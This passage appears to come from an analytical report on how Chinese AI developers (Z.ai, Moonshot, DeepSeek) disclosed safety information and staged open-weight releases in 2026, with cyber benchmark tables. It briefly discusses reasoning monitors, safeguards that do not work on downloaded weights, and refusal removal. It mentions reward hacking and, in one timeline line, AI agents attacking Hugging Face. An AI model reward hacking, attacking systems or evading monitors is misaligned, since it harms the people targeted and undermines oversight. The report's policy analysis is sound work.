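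Foreign audiences might still encourage openness, because revenue may be the wrong measure of their influence. People who pay MiniMax to generate videos care about the price and the picture, and few of them will read a post about training agents. Foreign researchers do read such posts, and DeepSeek evidently values their opinion, since it made the effort to publish R1 in *Nature*. This explanation is reasonable but harder to test, because foreign revenue is a single published figure, while nobody has measured how much each company wants scientists to admire it.

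Another reply is that MiniMax has more to fear from foreign bans than Z.ai, which could therefore warn people about GLM-5.3 at less risk. This explains the difference only if MiniMax's fear of foreign bans outweighs Z.ai's fear of losing its Chinese state customers, and there is no evidence that it does.

The comparison also has a weakness, because reward hacking is partly an engineering problem. It ruins training runs, so other engineers want to know how a company dealt with it and respect a good solution. A developer can write about it at length without testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. DeepSeek was frank about agents but still received an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Colville's ranking is also one analyst's reading of the papers, without a score that others could check.

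### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Comparing one company's releases over time holds constant many of the factors that differ between companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing results on how well its safeguards worked, and two months later it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. The regulator, the founders and the underlying model were the same. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that all the improvement came from further training of GLM-5.2's base.

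Z.ai called the model's cyber capability "emergent" and wrote that it had developed faster than expected. Inferential Gap calls "emergent" a little misleading, because the company had deliberately added training data and exercises on finding vulnerabilities.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available through its coding products from the first day. It then planned to let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, open it to software developers through a programming interface, and release the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. Moonshot had also released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model went online, but it seems to have needed that time for technical preparation.

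On its own servers, Z.ai uses a classifier and a program that monitors the model's reasoning to catch harmful cyber activity. Neither works on downloaded copies, so for those Z.ai relies on safety training. The company acknowledged that no developer can control every later modification, but it did not say whether it would test the model with its refusals removed. Inferential Gap also criticised the plan to release the weights two weeks after launch, because a fixed date does not allow for a delay if the results are bad.

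Z.ai published a lot about what GLM-5.3 can do. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares it with its predecessor and leading American models on three cyber benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities), % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitGym (building attacks), tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 293 |
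| ExploitBench (building attacks), score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

The card also explains how Z.ai ran the tests, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that, in a separate campaign, the company counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects and rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity.

GLM-5.3's weights came out about two weeks after the launch, with a model card that contains no safety results. Users can look up how well the model attacks software, but the card gives no refusal or jailbreak rates, no findings from the security partners, no comparison of the model before and after the extra safety work, and nothing on biological or chemical risks.

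Z.ai probably has at least some of these results. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), published in November 2026 by three Z.ai staff and five people from Concordia AI, states that Z.ai released the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If so, Z.ai had findings about the model's safety and left them out of the document that most downloaders would consult. This is better evidence of withheld results than a company's failure to mention testing at all, although outsiders don't know what the evaluations covered.

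Z.ai's omissions are consistent with a commercial motive, since cyber scores help sell a model and jailbreak rates don't. But the warning was more than advertising, because it delayed a product that competitors and users were waiting for.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai may have kept a little control, since IlSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review. However, the DeepLearning.AI article describes it as an MIT licence, which normally has no such condition.

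### Moonshot's cyber limits

Moonshot went further than Z.ai by giving a figure for the effect of its safeguards. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and exercises, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It kept the model's general coding skills. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

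This amounts to a small risk report, and Moonshot published it before the weights, which it planned to release by 4 November. The report is still narrow, and nobody outside the company had verified the scores. Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro remained better at hacking than its predecessor.

Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse does. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences available, because users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. But users can supply the missing information through documents or tools. Moonshot had also kept the coding skills that hacking depends on, so the 9.5-point difference does not show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore.

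Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise covers only cyber risk, and still allows the company to release a model as good at hacking as the best one already available.

### Concordia's monitoring and its framework with Z.ai

Outsiders can follow some of these risks without waiting for companies to publish. Concordia AI's monitoring platform and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both test models from many developers, but this kind of testing mostly tracks what a model can do and can't show how people use the copies they have downloaded. For that, Tse and colleagues recommend indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed models, modified versions that appear on public websites, and a shared system for warning others about incidents. They concede that these methods would miss much of the misuse.

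Their guidance for developers goes beyond what Z.ai did publicly with GLM-5.3. They want developers to attack their own models before release, for instance by retraining them for harmful tasks, and to judge the risk by the most dangerous version they can produce. Developers should also compare that version with models that are already available. A model that surpasses the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. Developers should release detailed model cards and evaluation data with the weights.

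The guidance contains no test results, and its list of risks leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say they omitted it because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse than it is for closed models. Even so, the guidance makes it hard for Z.ai to excuse publishing so little by claiming not to know what a good report on an open-weight model contains.

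Z.ai's work with Concordia also complicates the argument that companies act only when an outsider has leverage. Concordia can't fine Z.ai or take away its customers, yet Z.ai's staff helped to write a standard that the company's latest model card does not meet. Z.ai may have valued Concordia's expertise, or good publicity that would require little of the company until its next release.

### Several causes at once

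Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all took new steps between August and December 2026. Much else was changing over the same months.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | DeepSeek reportedly raises about $7.5 billion |
| July | Z.ai launches a $4 billion share sale; OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; British and American officials test Kimi K3 |
| August | Z.ai warns about GLM-5.3 and releases the weights two weeks later |
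| September | TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework |
| October | China proposes export controls on AI hacking tools; Moonshot announces its cyber limits |
| November | Z.ai and Concordia AI publish their framework |
| December | DeepSeek publishes a summary of its risk policy |

The timing of events weakens official concern as an explanation. TC260 published its new guidance a month after Z.ai's warning. China's proposed export controls would ban exports of technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities, but they were published only about a week before Moonshot's announcement. That is far too little time to filter the training data for a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters and train it. Officials may have spoken to the companies privately beforehand, but the public documents could at most have influenced how Moonshot presented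 a decision it had already made.

Money doesn't explain the timing well either. Z.ai became more cautious soon after it launched the share sale, and Inferential Gap argues that the company's new access to investors made safety spending easier. But Alibaba and ByteDance had been rich for years without publishing more. The new funds probably helped Z.ai pay for tests without being the reason it wanted them.

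Model capability fits the differences between developers better. Z.ai issued its warning when GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, Moonshot cited the frontier to justify its limits, and DeepSeek's policy requires stricter checks for models that match the frontier. All three companies accepted that a model needs more caution when it can do something no downloadable model could do before. The link to capability also fits the late-start explanation, since Chinese developers would have had less to warn about while their models were well behind.

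But capability alone can't explain the difference. In Z.ai's comparison, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, only 1.2 points below GLM-5.3. Yet Inferential Gap, writing the day after Z.ai's warning, knew of no other Chinese developer that had staged a release for safety. Z.ai may have worried most about its model's large gains in building working attacks, which is more dangerous than finding flaws. Its leaders' long interest in safety, including Tang Jie's plan for interpretability research, could also have made them quicker to act on the same evidence.

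Foreign developers plausibly influenced Z.ai. Tang's July letter mentioned American models whose release had been delayed, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, had published its approach to staged releases of open weights two weeks before Z.ai's announcement.

Foreign pressure is at least as plausible an explanation for Moonshot. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, wrote their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before Moonshot released the weights of K3, its previous flagship. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes alarm among American national security officials over Chinese models like K3, which combined strong coding skills and open weights with a lack of guardrails. The US government was considering restrictions. Moonshot would have had good reason to show that its next model was safer, whether to satisfy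 foreign critics or to avoid a ban.

Three companies are too few to separate these causes, especially since they were watching one another. In August Inferential Gap predicted that Z.ai's example would put pressure on other Chinese developers with similarly capable models. If Moonshot was responding to Z.ai, counting the two as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence for whatever caused the change. The comparison is also biased, because it would miss any developer that quietly delayed a model or removed dangerous data from its training.

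Nearly all the new disclosure concerns hacking. DeepSeek has also promised to test for chemical and biological harm, but neither Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 nor Moonshot's announcement includes any results on chemical or biological risks. Such results don't help sell a model, so publishing a bad one would be much stronger evidence that Chinese developers had changed their attitude to disclosure.
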